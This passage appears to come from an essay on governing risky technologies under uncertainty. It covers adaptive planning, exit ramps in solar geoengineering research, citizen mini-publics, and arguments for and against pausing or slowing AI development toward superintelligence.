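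Their second method, adaptive planning, is more practical. Planners design a policy to change as events unfold or society's values change. They explore a wide range of possible futures, work out which actions would suit each, and choose signals to monitor. They take only urgent steps that they won't regret in any likely future, and specify in advance what they will do when a signal reaches a given value. A review every five years would be less flexible, because it would come on schedule whether or not anything had happened.

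Adaptive planning suits the Dutch flood defences better than it suits a launch of superintelligence, because engineers can raise a dike that turns out to be too low. If the launch causes extinction, nobody can adjust the plan afterwards, so all the adaptation has to come before it. Signals are also easier to find for facts than for values. A gauge can show that a river has risen, but no comparable instrument can show that people's moral views have improved.

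### When research changes what is at stake

In the decision tree, the choice itself stays the same while people learn. *Normative Uncertainty in Solar Climate Engineering Research Governance* (Hofbauer 2023) considers a case where this may be false. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could slow global warming by reflecting some sunlight. The regional effects are uncertain, and no amount of research would remove all of that uncertainty. Countries also disagree about how to distribute the benefits and harms justly.

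Research may keep the option open while people learn more, but a research programme also creates institutions, careers and investments that depend on it. Hofbauer warns of lock-in, in which people who set out to learn whether the technology is a good idea end up looking for ways to use it. Critics also fear that the mere prospect of a technical remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. If so, research could make the world more dependent on the technology before anyone has decided to use it.

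Hofbauer's remedy includes "exit ramps", a proposal from a 2021 report by the US National Academies. These are criteria and procedures, set in advance, for ending a line of research or the whole programme. He wants some to be fixed, such as a rule against research that risks catastrophe, and others to change as people learn more.

The same worry applies to Bostrom's advice to reach capability quickly and then pause. By the time of the pause, a company may have spent enormous sums on a system it could sell at once, and its rivals may be only months behind. Safety research would be most productive then, but the pressure to launch would also be greatest. Someone who doubts that the company would pause has a good reason to want slower progress earlier, even if each month of delay at that stage improves safety less.

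### What a public procedure can do

Hofbauer doubts that a formula such as expected choiceworthiness can guide global policy, because the formula is for one person's uncertainty, while governments have to answer to people with different interests and values. He turns from just outcomes to just procedures. In his view, everyone affected should be able to take part as an equal, at least through representatives, and the procedure should take account of past injustice. He cites a warning that Western researchers who call for a ban on solar engineering may themselves be deciding on behalf of poorer countries.

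One instrument he considers is a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen to represent the population, who hear evidence and deliberate. Such a group can reveal disagreements that a simple vote would hide. Two members may both vote against a 40% risk of extinction although one would accept 30% and the other no more than 2%. If the organizers ask for their limits and reasons, they would learn that the first member counts only living people and the second also counts later generations.

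Discussion may also narrow the disagreement, since some of it may rest on factual mistakes or on principles that people abandon once they see what follows from them. Even if both members keep their limits, they may agree to continue safety research until the risk is below 2%, unless the first member thinks too many people would die because of the wait. But experts who present only one side can steer the group, and Hofbauer acknowledges that mini-publics can reinforce existing power.

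If disagreement remains, a fair procedure can still make a decision legitimate, meaning that people who think it mistaken have reason to accept it. A legitimate decision can still be wrong, and a procedure can't be neutral about everything. Hofbauer's "guardrails", for example, exclude racist and imperialist values, among others. Those exclusions are easy to defend, but they are moral judgements that the participants have to accept before they begin. Deciding whether to give future people a representative is a harder judgement of the same kind, because it could determine which risks the group will accept.

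### Calls to slow AI

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to accept such evaluators. People with very different limits on extinction risk could support using evaluators as a first step because it would give them better information before a launch, though they would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

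Häggström had earlier criticised both Amodei and Bostrom for arguing for faster AI development, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom argues against slowing mainly because of what could go wrong in the attempt. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. If computer hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards, and society will have had less time to adapt to weaker systems. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful control apparatus that could become oppressive.

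Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and they don't apply equally to every kind of pause. A leading company can delay its launch without a new regulator, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but he estimates the current lead at a few months. An effective international ban could last much longer and stop work from moving to other countries, but it would be the hardest to end.

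A temporary pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. It could also happen without weakness of will, if the people in charge and their successors are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. To guard against this, a pause could begin with an agreed date or test result that would end it unless people gave new reasons to continue. But this rule would also pressure people to launch when the date arrived, even if they had not learned what they were waiting to learn.
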